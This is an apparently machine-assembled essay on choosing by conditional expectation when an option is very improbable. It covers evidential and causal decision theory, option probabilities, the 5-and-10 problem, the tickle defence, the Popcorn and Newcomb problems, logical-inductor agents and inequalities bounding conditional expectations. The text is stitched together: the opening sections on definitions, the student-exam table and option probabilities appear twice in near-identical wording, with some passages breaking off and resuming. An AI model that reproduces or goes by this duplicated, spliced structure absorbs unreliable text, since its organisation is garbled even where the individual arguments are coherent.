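# Choosing by Conditional Expectation When an Option Is Very Improbable: Exponential Scoring and Its Trade-offs

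## What it means to choose by conditional expectation

Decision theory is the study of how someone ought to choose among options when the results are uncertain. Most versions rank options by expected utility, which is an average of how good the possible results are, weighted by their probabilities. The versions differ over which probabilities to use. One long-standing answer is to use the probabilities given that the chooser takes the option. She then picks the option with the highest conditional expectation, which is how well things should be expected to go given that she takes it.

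Choosing by conditional expectation runs into difficulty when the chooser is nearly certain not to take an option. The conditional expectation averages only over the possibilities in which she takes it. If those possibilities have almost no probability, the average depends on a tiny part of her probability distribution, and if they have zero probability, the average is undefined. Exponential scoring is one proposed repair, which lowers an option's score for having been improbable beforehand. Whether the repair is worth its drawbacks depends on exactly what goes wrong, and explaining that requires some definitions.

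### Worlds, options and utilities

A *world* is one complete way things might be, including what the chooser does. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* gives an example from horse racing, in which you bet $1 on Kelso and he wins in one possible situation, and you bet $30 on Trigger and a different horse wins in another. An *event* is a set of worlds, and an option is the event made up of all the worlds in which the chooser does a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats acts the same way and adds that they divide up the worlds without overlap, so that the chooser does exactly one of the available acts in every world.

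Each world w has a probability P(w) under the chooser's model and a utility U(w), which measures how much the chooser wants w to be the real world. The probabilities of all worlds add up to 1.

- The *option probability* P(a) is the sum of P(w) over the worlds in which the chooser takes option a. It is the probability, before the choice, that she will take a.
- The *conditional expectation* E[U|a] is the sum of P(w) × U(w) over those same worlds, divided by P(a).

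The division makes the probabilities inside a add up to 1 again, so that the result is a proper average.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which a student wonders whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing without fun has utility 1, failing without fun has −8, passing with fun has 5, and failing with fun has −2. To turn this into a full set of worlds, we also need her probability of studying, which we set at 60%.

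| World | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies and passes | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Studies and fails | 0.06 | −8 | −0.48 |
| Doesn't study and passes | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Doesn't study and fails | 0.32 | −2 | −0.64 |

The products for studying add up to 0.06, and dividing by the option probability of 0.6 gives a conditional expectation of 0.1. For not studying, they add up to −0.24, and dividing by 0.4 gives −0.6, so she should study. The student in the textbook had at first reached the opposite conclusion by noticing that having fun is better whether she passes or fails. That reasoning ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing, which the conditional probabilities account for.

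Now suppose she gives herself only a 1% chance of studying. The probabilities of the two studying worlds shrink to 0.009 and 0.001, their products add up to 0.001, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.1 again. The answer would still be 0.1 at one in a million, because the option's probability scales both the sum and the divisor and so cancels. At zero, the same calculation gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

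### The plain rule and its home

The *plain rule* is to take the option with the highest E[U|a], whatever its probability. It is the central rule of evidential decision theory, whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965, second edition 1983). Ahmed, who defends the theory, states the rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." A good result counts in favour of an option if the option indicates it, whether or not the option causes it.

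Causal decision theory evaluates an option only by what it would cause. Suppose you are convinced that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Taking up smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene. That is a reason to abstain under evidential decision theory, at least in its simplest application, but not under causal decision theory, because abstaining wouldn't change your genes.

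The dispute between the two camps matters here because the standard causal calculation never divides by P(a). The chooser first fixes the probabilities of the background states, then works out what each option would produce in each state. Jeffrey's definition requires options to have probabilities. Causal decision theory permits this but does not require it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

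### Probabilities for one's own choices

One reason to let a chooser hold a probability for the very thing she is deciding is that her choice is an event in the world like any other. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* contrasts Leonard Savage's framework, in which beliefs concern only states outside the agent, with that of Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which a single assignment of probabilities covers every proposition, including those about the agent. People also predict their own choices all the time. In an example from Hájek (2016), *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, you may think in the afternoon that you are as likely as not to pick the red wine at dinner. If you could hold no such probability while deliberating, your estimate would have to vanish when you opened the wine list and reappear when you ordered, and Hájek finds nothing in the ordinary rules for revising beliefs that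 would produce this.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think the estimate of an option's probability should go. Spohn's simplest argument is that it doesn't affect the choice, since a decision maker picks the act she likes most, however probable or improbable it was. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from bets. Suppose you prefer a to b, and someone offers you a bet that pays a stake S if you do a. Since a is up to you, you can take the bet and do a, and at any price up to S this leaves you no worse off than doing a without the bet. Your fair price is therefore the whole stake. If degrees of belief are fair betting rates, you are certain that you will do a. But Levi holds that nobody can deliberate about an act she is certain she won't perform. So b was never open to you, the only available options are the rational ones, and principles of rational choice never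 exclude anything. Levi would rather give up option probabilities than accept this conclusion.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, had already disputed the step about the price. Your willingness to take the bet *together with* doing a does not settle what you would pay for the bet separately. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he is unsure whether he will swerve. Levi replies that, for someone who is still deliberating, the bet never comes separately from the act. Rabinowicz anticipated this reply and largely grants it, but he thinks it shows only that bets are a poor way to measure this particular belief. He also argues, against Spohn, that the belief is useful, because a deliberator can sensibly spend less time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose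 anyway.

I doubt this is a deep disagreement about the world. Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that much of it is verbal.

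## What it means to choose by conditional expectation

Decision theory studies how someone ought to choose among options when the results are uncertain. Most versions rank options by expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible results are, weighted by their probabilities. The versions differ over which probabilities to use. One long-standing answer is to use the probability of each result given that the chooser takes the option. An option's conditional expectation is then how well she should expect things to go given that she takes it, and she chooses the option with the highest one.

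The method runs into trouble with options that the chooser is nearly certain not to take. A conditional expectation averages only over the possibilities in which she takes the option. If those possibilities have almost no probability, the average has little to support it, and if they have zero probability, it is undefined. Exponential scoring, one proposed repair, lowers an option's score for having been improbable beforehand. Whether the repair is worth its drawbacks depends on exactly what goes wrong, which requires some definitions to explain.

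### Worlds, options and utilities

A *world* is one complete way that things might be, including what the chooser does. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with horse races: in one possible situation you bet $1 on Kelso and he wins, and in another you bet $30 on Trigger and a different horse wins. An *event* is a set of worlds. An option is the event containing all the worlds in which the chooser does a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats acts in the same way and adds that in every world the chooser does exactly one of the available acts.

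The chooser's model assigns each world w a probability P(w), and these probabilities sum to 1 over all worlds. Each world also has a utility U(w), which measures how much the chooser wants that world to be the real one.

- The *option probability* P(a) is the sum of P(w) over the worlds in which the chooser takes option a. It is the probability, before the choice, that she will take a.
- The *conditional expectation* E[U|a] is the sum of P(w) × U(w) over those same worlds, divided by P(a).

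The division makes the probabilities inside a add up to 1 again, so that the result is a proper average.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing without any fun has utility 1, failing without any fun has −8, passing with fun has 5, and failing with fun has −2. To assign a probability to every world, we also need her probability of studying, which we will assume is 60%.

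| World | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies and passes | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Studies and fails | 0.06 | −8 | −0.48 |
| Doesn't study and passes | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Doesn't study and fails | 0.32 | −2 | −0.64 |

The products for studying add up to 0.06, and dividing by the option probability of 0.6 gives a conditional expectation of 0.1. For not studying they add up to −0.24, and dividing by 0.4 gives −0.6, so she should study. The student in the textbook at first concluded that she should not, because having fun is better whether she passes or fails. That reasoning ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing, which the conditional probabilities account for.

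Now suppose she gives herself only a 1% chance of studying. The probabilities of the two worlds in which she studies fall to 0.009 and 0.001, their products add up to 0.001, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.1 again. The answer would still be 0.1 if the chance were one in a million, because the option's probability multiplies both the sum and the divisor and so cancels. If the chance were zero, the calculation would give 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

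### The plain rule and its home

The *plain rule* is to take the option with the highest E[U|a], however improbable that option is. It is the central rule of evidential decision theory, whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965, second edition 1983). Ahmed, who defends the theory, states the rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Under this rule, a good result that an option indicates counts in the option's favour, whether or not the option causes it.

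Under causal decision theory, you judge an option only by what it would cause. Suppose you are convinced that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene, which is a reason to abstain under evidential decision theory, at least in its simplest application. Causal decision theory gives you no such reason, because abstaining wouldn't change your genes.

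Jeffrey's definition requires options to have probabilities because it divides by P(a), the probability of the option. The usual causal calculation does not divide by P(a), and this difference matters when an option is improbable. In the causal calculation, the chooser starts from the probabilities of the background states and works out what each option would produce in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theory permits options to have probabilities but does not require it.

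### Probabilities for one's own choices

The case for letting an agent assign a probability to her own choice, odd as that may seem, starts from the observation that the choice is an event in the world like any other. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* contrasts Savage's framework, in which the agent has beliefs only about states outside herself, with Jeffrey and Bolker's, in which a single probability assignment covers every proposition, including those about her.

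People also predict their own choices all the time, and *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) argues that they can keep doing so while they deliberate. In one of Hájek's examples, discussed in *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019), you think beforehand that you are as likely as not to pick the red wine at dinner. If you could not hold such a probability while deliberating, your estimate would have to disappear when you began to choose and return when you finished, and the ordinary rules for revising beliefs on evidence would produce neither change. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. For example, a detective who is still considering new evidence has no settled view on whether the butler did it.

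Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think that a decision maker should not assign probabilities to her own options. Spohn's simplest argument is that these probabilities make no difference to the choice, since she picks the act she likes most, however probable it was. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from bets. Suppose you prefer a to b, and someone offers you a bet that pays a stake S if you do a. Since a is up to you, you can take the bet and do a, and at any price up to S this leaves you no worse off than doing a without the bet. Your fair price is therefore the whole stake. If degrees of belief are fair betting rates, you are certain that you will do a. But Levi holds that nobody can deliberate about an act she is certain she won't perform. It follows that b was never open to you, and that principles of rational choice never exclude anything. Levi would rather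 give up option probabilities than accept this.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, had already disputed the step about the price. He argues that your willingness to take the bet together with doing a does not determine what you would pay for the bet separately. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be prepared to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that someone who is still deliberating never faces the bet separately. Rabinowicz anticipated this reply and largely grants it, but he thinks it shows only that bets are a poor way to measure this belief. Against Spohn, he adds that the belief is useful, because a deliberator can sensibly spend less time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose.

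Some of the dispute is probably verbal. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, imagine a man whose digital assistant keeps estimates of what he will do next. The man and the assistant together have option probabilities even if the man alone has none, and whether to call them his beliefs is a matter of taste. But if Spohn and Levi are right, P(a) is missing for every option, even the likely ones, and Jeffrey's ratio is never available. The plain rule could still be used. Frank Ramsey thought in 1929 that one can have a degree of belief in a result given an act without any definite degree of belief in the act, and Rabinowicz suggests that evidential decision theorists could likewise keep the conditional probabilities without assigning probabilities to the options. Exponential scoring needs P(a) to penalize improbable options, so it is of interest only for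 choosers whose models contain that number.

### When the option probability is zero

Choosing by conditional expectation runs into difficulty when an option has probability zero, and a perfectly rational agent seems bound to face this case. In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) considers an agent who compares E[U|A] with E[U|B] and finds that A has the higher value. Because she is perfectly rational, she has no chance of doing B, so P(B) = 0 and E[U|B] is undefined. But without E[U|B], she cannot make the comparison that justified preferring A.

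Pruss's first reaction was that this hardly matters, because real people are imperfect and always have some chance of choosing B by mistake. He gives two reasons for not being satisfied with this answer. The first is that even if you are imperfect, you may think you have exactly zero chance of choosing a year of torture over a donut, and then it is hard to say how choosing the donut is rational. Pruss leaves open whether this objection is good. One reply is that people do tick wrong boxes, even on important forms.

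Pruss's other reason, which is harder to dismiss, concerns Good's Theorem. The theorem says that, under certain independence conditions, the expected value of a perfectly rational choice made with more information is no lower than that of one made with less. This is false for imperfectly rational agents. To draw conclusions about rationality from the theorem, we therefore need to make sense of an agent who is certain to maximise expected utility, but the conditional expectations are undefined for such an agent. Pruss thinks one could probably restate the theorem for imperfect agents who come closer and closer to perfection, though he would prefer not to have to.

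An agent who has to work out what she will do can also avoid the problem by comparing her options while she is still unsure, because P(B) drops to zero only afterwards, when she no longer needs it. This does not help an agent whose model already describes her accurately enough to settle what she will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers this case, using a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. Given a sufficiently accurate description of both, the proposition that the agent takes a has probability zero for every a that it will not in fact take. This is true whether or not the agent is rational. A deterministic agent about to make a terrible choice gives probability zero to the good option it will not take, so Pruss's appeal to imperfection does not solve the problem.

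Soares and Fallenstein accept that making the agent uncertain about its own action partly solves this problem, but they find the solution unsatisfactory. They also think that randomness in the environment does not help much, because if an option comes about only through a malfunction, its expectation is defined but may still be misleading.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a minimal example of the problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows which bill it will take, the other has probability zero, so the agent divides by zero when it tries to calculate that bill's conditional expectation. Further learning or thinking does not remove the error. Ignoring options with undefined expectations does not solve the problem either. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the five. The expectation for the five is 5 and the expectation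 for the ten is undefined, so an agent that ranks only the options it can evaluate takes the five. This confirms its prediction, but it gets five dollars less than it could have.

Conditional probability is undefined for a condition of probability zero only if it is defined as a ratio. In other theories, associated with Karl Popper, it can exist even then, and Fitelson and Hájek (2017), in *Declarations of independence*, argue for adopting one. These theories avoid the division, but something other than the ratio must then determine the conditional probabilities. If the student gives studying probability zero, her probabilities for the four worlds in the table are equally compatible with a 90% chance of passing given that she studies and with a 10% chance. A 90% chance makes studying the better option, with an expectation of 0.1 against −0.6, while a 10% chance gives it an expectation of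 −7.1.

### Tiny chances of vast prizes

This puzzle is easy to confuse with a better-known one about small probabilities, often called Pascal's mugging. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a version of the better-known puzzle. You hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, each of which looked good, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and you die that night.

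In that story, the *prize* is improbable given the option. You may be very likely to swap tickets, and the conditional expectation of swapping is well defined. If value is measured in years, that expectation has close to fifty thousand digits. The puzzle is whether to be guided by it. With the torture and the donut, the *option* is improbable, but its outcome may be quite certain, since you get tortured if you choose the torture. The small probability multiplies the prize in the devil's offer, whereas the plain rule divides by the small probability P(a).

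The two problems therefore need different remedies. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an upper limit on the value of payoffs is enough to make someone who ranks prospects by expected value eventually refuse the devil's offers, though they think such a limit has unattractive consequences of its own. But limiting utility doesn't make an undefined conditional expectation defined. The student's utilities all lie between −8 and 5, yet if she is certain not to study, the sum for studying is still 0 divided by 0.

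## How an improbable option can come out best

When an option's probability is tiny but not zero, its conditional expectation exists and can still mislead. One cause is selection. If the chooser takes an option only in unusually good worlds, its conditional expectation includes good fortune that the option did nothing to bring about. The other is a lack of correction, since a chooser who never takes an option never finds out whether she was right about what would follow from it. (Sampling error, which affects estimates from a small number of cases, is a separate matter.)

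### Rare options in lucky worlds

Suppose lucky worlds have a total probability of 0.01 and the chooser cannot tell whether she is in one. Option N yields 0.6 in ordinary worlds and 0.9 in lucky ones. Option R yields 0.1 less in each. She never takes R in ordinary worlds and takes it 1 time in 100 in lucky ones.

| World and option | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, takes N | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.594 |
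| Lucky, takes N | 0.0099 | 0.9 | 0.00891 |
| Lucky, takes R | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.00008 |

R's option probability is 0.0001, so its conditional expectation is 0.00008 / 0.0001 = 0.8. For N, the products add up to 0.60291, and dividing by its option probability of 0.9999 gives about 0.603. Under the plain rule she should therefore take R, although R is worse than N in every world. She would get 0.503 on average if she always took R and 0.603 if she always took N.

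The gap of 0.197 between the two conditional expectations has two parts. Taking R makes her outcome worse by 0.1. But learning that she takes R raises the probability of a lucky world from about 0.01 to 1, and because lucky worlds are better by 0.3, this adds 0.297. The plain rule counts both parts, though only the loss of 0.1 is an effect of R.

R can come out ahead with less extreme selection. It does so whenever the probability of a lucky world given R exceeds its probability given N by more than 1/3, because 1/3 of 0.3 offsets R's 0.1 disadvantage. With these numbers, she only needs to be roughly 50 times as likely to take R in a lucky world as in an ordinary one. An option she took half the time could not benefit this way, because at most 1/50 of the worlds in which she took it could be lucky.

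Someone who follows the plain rule would take R in ordinary worlds too, so the model is wrong about her. The figure of 0.8 holds only as long as she does not act on it. If she made a habit of taking R, its option probability would rise and its conditional expectation would fall towards 0.503. The probabilities in the example therefore cannot describe a consistent follower of the plain rule, though they could describe, for example, how she has chosen in the past.

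*Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) describes a similar case, the Popcorn Problem. You are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure the vendor has sold out, so you decide to stay in your seat. You also believe that the word "POPCORN!!!" flashes on the screen, too briefly for you to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn. You think you are so suggestible that you will go if and only if the signal influences you. You are therefore very unlikely to go, and much less likely to go and find none. Given that you go, there is almost certainly popcorn, so under the plain rule you should go. Yet you are nearly sure there is no popcorn, and a wasted trip is the worst of the four possible outcomes. Unlike R, which is worse than N in every world, going is the better option if there is popcorn.

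Selection can also make a good option look bad. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best action, it has therefore been compromised and would pay a significant sum to be reset. This damage lowers the best action's conditional expectation, so the inferior action's may be higher.

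The conditional expectations in these cases are accurate forecasts. Someone who learned only that the chooser had taken R would be right to expect 0.8. But selection undermines the premise that such a forecast also measures how good it would be to take the option. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* quotes Jeffrey's defence of that premise, which is that you may evaluate an act as you would a news item, "for you make the news". In the lucky-world example, however, the chooser makes only part of the news, because she controls whether she takes R but not whether the world is lucky. Causal decision theorists reject the premise for this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

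### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists can reply without recommending R. They can argue that a chooser who knows her own motives has already taken the correlation into account. In the earlier example, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. If the gene can lead you to smoke only by giving you the taste, then once you've noticed the taste, you can smoke without getting any more evidence that you have the gene.

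This defence takes its name from a version of Newcomb's problem. You may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calculates that if the predictor is right 90% of the time, the conditional expectation is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Yet whatever the opaque box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking it alone. Now suppose that your left little finger tickles if and only if the million is there. Once you know whether it tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about the money.

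People don't usually have such a tickle, but Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated chooser always has a *metatickle*, a proposition about her own beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out the argument in symbols. Here A is the act, S is the state of the world that matters to her, C is the common cause of A and S, and T is the metatickle.

1. C influences the act only through her beliefs and desires, so P(A|T and C) = P(A|T and not-C).
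2. She knows her beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1 and T can drop out, leaving P(A|C) = P(A|not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so P(C|A) = P(C|not-A).
4. The act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C, so P(S|A and T) = P(S|T).

With the correlation gone, she gets the same answer from conditional expectations as from the causal calculation.

In the lucky-world example, suppose she feels an urge to take R in one lucky world in 50 and never in an ordinary one, and gives in to it half the time. The option probability of R is still 0.0001. If she feels the urge, she knows that the world is lucky, and N has the higher conditional expectation, 0.9 against 0.8. If she doesn't feel it, she is certain not to take R, so R's conditional expectation is undefined. To compare the options, she has to allow a small chance of taking R through a slip unrelated to luck,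 and then N is again higher, at about 0.603 against 0.503. Knowing her motives corrects the overvaluation of R, but it can also reduce R's probability to zero.

The defence makes strong assumptions about the chooser. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists two: a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and she is fully or sufficiently aware of these. Eells had also assumed that the act and the state are independent given their common cause, but he and Sober defend evidential decision theory without this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

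Deliberation may also not give her the self-knowledge she needs. Huttegger discusses a model by Brian Skyrms in which a deliberator becomes more confident that she will take whichever act currently has the higher conditional expectation. As she approaches certainty about either act, the correlation between act and state weakens. In Newcomb's problem, she may at first lean towards one box. Once this correlation has weakened so much that the million is only 0.001 more probable given one box than given both, the two acts have equal conditional expectations and she stops deliberating. She is then almost, but not entirely, sure that she should take one box.

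Huttegger replies that a rational deliberator would not stop at a tie while her act was still evidence about the money. In his own model, the correlation keeps shrinking even when the acts are tied, and she always ends up taking both boxes. Khan applies this model to a problem in which Death, who is good at predicting where people will be, is coming for a woman who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Whichever city she leans towards looks like the wrong one. Where her deliberation ends can depend on exactly how the correlation fades, but in Newcomb's problem it does not. The lucky-world example is like Newcomb's problem in that N is better by the same amount in every world, so the tickle defence works there if the chooser can find out what is influencing her choice.

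### When the motive is hidden

In another version of the case, a cue that the chooser cannot detect replaces the urge. The cue makes her take R in 1 lucky world in 100, but the beliefs and desires she is aware of are the same in every world. Knowing them therefore does not change the conditional expectations, which are still 0.8 for R and 0.603 for N. The first step of Eells's argument fails because her beliefs and desires do not account for the connection between luck and taking R.

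Eells's assumptions suggest an answer. If a hidden cue makes her take R, she is not acting on a rational evaluation of her options. Taking R *because the plain rule favours it* is a different event, and it need not be evidence of luck. If her model separates the two events and gives the second a positive probability unrelated to luck, the second event's conditional expectation is 0.503 and the problem disappears. But a model that records only which option she takes cannot separate them, and almost all of R's probability may come from the cue. The defence can therefore work despite a hidden motive, but only if the model includes more detail about how she comes to act.

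Huttegger accepts a limit of this kind. He thinks the two decision theories still conflict only when the decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent. This exception may be minor for ordinary choices, but it matters a great deal for very improbable options, because if she is nearly certain to take N, much of the remaining probability of R may come from lapses and outside influences.

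The Popcorn Problem raises a further difficulty, because independence is not enough there. Sobel grants, for the sake of argument, that deliberation would eventually make your going for popcorn independent of whether there is any. Going has the higher conditional expectation at the start, so you become more confident that you will go. Since going is evidence of popcorn, you also become more confident that there is some. By the end you are nearly certain of both. Going and popcorn are no longer correlated, but you now expect to find popcorn whatever you do, and your only evidence for this is your own inclination to go. This matters because the right choice depends on whether there is popcorn, whereas in the lucky-world example N is better whatever she believes about luck.

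Sobel also considers a revision that Jeffrey once favoured, under which you should choose only *ratifiable* options. An option is ratifiable if, supposing that you finally decide on it, no other option has a higher conditional expectation. If you decide to go for popcorn, you become nearly sure that there is some, so going is ratifiable. If you decide to stay, learning that you were going after all would still suggest that the signal had influenced you. Going would then have the higher conditional expectation, so the revised rule excludes staying, even though it is the sensible option.

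Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, argued that even ideal followers of the two theories would sometimes act differently when neither option is better in every state. I find this persuasive against the claim that self-knowledge always removes the problem, because the deliberator can lose the correlation and still have an unfounded belief.

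Soares and Fallenstein give another case that they think the tickle defence cannot handle. An artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million in two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent knows all this. Once it has received the message, it loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so under the plain rule it pays. But paying cannot prevent a scandal. An agent that always pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

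Here, once the message has arrived, there is a scandal if and only if the agent refuses. Learning more about its own motives does not weaken this correlation as long as both choices remain possible. If the agent learns enough to settle its choice, the other option has probability zero and therefore no conditional expectation to compare.

### Beliefs that nothing corrects

In the examples of selection, the forecasts are accurate but the chooser uses them for the wrong purpose. When she never takes an option, the forecast for it may itself be wrong. This can happen in the 5-and-10 problem, the earlier case of an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The usual ratio is undefined for a bill the agent is certain not to take, but the agent may still reach a false conclusion about that bill by other reasoning.

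*Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that reasons by proof. The agent looks for a proof of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, because it can prove that it would get $5 by taking the $5 and nothing by taking the $10.

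The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which you can prove a statement if you can prove that a proof of it would make it true. Suppose there were a proof of the statement about getting $5 or nothing. The agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true because the agent gets $5. The second half would also be true because the agent does not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can prove that a proof would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

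*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) finds the same problem in an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that runs a kind of market, in which programs called traders bet on mathematical claims and the prices serve as probabilities. Garrabrant's agent repeatedly chooses between the $5, which gives it a utility of 0.5, and the $10, which gives it a utility of 1. Each time, it takes the $5 if the market gives that option the higher conditional expectation, and otherwise it takes the $10.

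Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money. The trader buys and sells conditional contracts, which are cancelled if their condition is not met. It uses them to set the expected utility at about 0.5 given that the agent takes the $5 and about 0 given that it takes the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The contracts about the $5 were priced correctly, and the mispriced contracts about the $10 are cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same thing next time. No other trader has enough money to change the prices much, so the agent keeps taking the $5 in the long run. Garrabrant calls this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable".

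The construction shows only that a logical inductor can behave this way. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat says that making the inductor logically consistent and certain of whatever has already been proved can fix this particular example. He thinks it illustrates harder problems, in which the agent cannot prove what its actions would lead to and has to generalise from experience. He adds, in reply to a question about the dominant trader, that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse, so researchers often have to study the worst case. Garrabrant also discusses making the agent try every option occasionally, which has its own difficulties.

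The $10 is undervalued, unlike R in the lucky-world example, so a rare option's conditional expectation can be too low as well as too high. When the agent chooses repeatedly, undervaluation is the more persistent mistake because the agent may never try the undervalued option. Taking an overvalued option reveals the error. Suppose the trader had instead set the expected utility at 0.9 given the $5 and 0.8 given the $10. The agent would still take the $5, but the contracts about the $5 would pay out at 0.5 and the trader would lose money. In a one-off choice, however, the chooser discovers an overvaluation only after acting on it.

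The plain rule also assumes that the chooser's conditional beliefs are accurate enough to act on, and the lack of correction undermines this assumption. Causal decision theory does not solve the problem, because she still needs a belief about what would happen if she took the option she never takes. Lowering the scores of improbable options does not solve it either. Doing so could stop her from taking R in the lucky-world example, but in the 5-and-10 problem it would lower the score of the $10, which is already too low.

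## How far a conditional expectation can exceed the overall average

An improbable option's conditional expectation can be well above the chooser's overall average, as R's was in the lucky-world example. The limit on how far above depends on how improbable the option is and how common very high utilities are. Several standard inequalities quantify this limit for any numerical quantity X and any event A with positive probability. Here X is the utility and A is the event that the chooser takes a particular option. We write p for P(A) and μ for the overall average E[X], and we call E[X|A] − μ the *excess*. All logarithms are natural.

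The overall average is p × E[X|A] + (1 − p) × E[X|not A], and rearranging gives

p × (E[X|A] − μ) = (1 − p) × (μ − E[X|not A]).

If event A has probability 0.5, the expectation given A can exceed the overall average only if the expectation given not-A falls short of it by the same amount. If A has probability 0.01, an excess of 99 requires a shortfall of only 1. The expectation given a rare event can therefore be far above the overall average while the expectation without that event is only slightly below it.

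*Resilience* (2017) uses the same relation in robust statistics, the study of how to estimate an average when some of the data may be corrupt. A distribution is *resilient* if discarding any small part of it moves its average only a little. The relation above converts the shift caused by discarding a small event into the average inside that event, which is why several of the inequalities below come from robust statistics.

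### Bounds from the average and the spread

Let I be 1 in the worlds where A happens and 0 in all others, so that E[X|A] = E[X × I] / p. If X is never negative, then X × I is never larger than X, and so

E[X|A] ≤ E[X] / p.

X reaches this *non-negative bound* when it is zero outside A, like the payout of a lottery ticket when A is the event that the ticket wins. With an average of 1, the bound is 100 at p = 0.01 and a million at p = 0.000001. Utilities have no natural zero, but if the chooser knows that X is never below some floor m, she can apply the bound to X − m, which limits the conditional expectation of X to at most m + (μ − m)/p.

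A better bound is available if the chooser also knows the standard deviation s. Since X − μ averages to zero, replacing I by I − p does not change the average of its product with X − μ. The excess is therefore E[(X − μ) × (I − p)] / p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, which here are s and √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by p gives the *variance bound*:

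E[X|A] ≤ μ + s × √((1 − p)/p).

*Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) proves this inequality when A is what remains after discarding a small part of the distribution. The same argument works when A is a rare event.

The variance bound is the tightest possible given only the average and the standard deviation. X reaches it when it equals μ + s√((1 − p)/p) throughout A and μ − s√(p/(1 − p)) everywhere else. At p = 0.01, X is then 9.95 standard deviations above average inside A and 0.10 below average outside it. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives this two-valued distribution as the extreme case in a closely related problem. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (2016) gives a general formula for the worst case over all distributions with a given average and standard deviation. For the average of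 the top p fraction of X, the formula reduces to the variance bound.

But the two-valued distribution is different for each p. For a single X with finite variance, the part of the variance that comes from A shrinks to zero as A becomes rarer. X therefore cannot keep reaching the bound, and the excess of its conditional expectation over its overall average must eventually grow more slowly than 1/√p.

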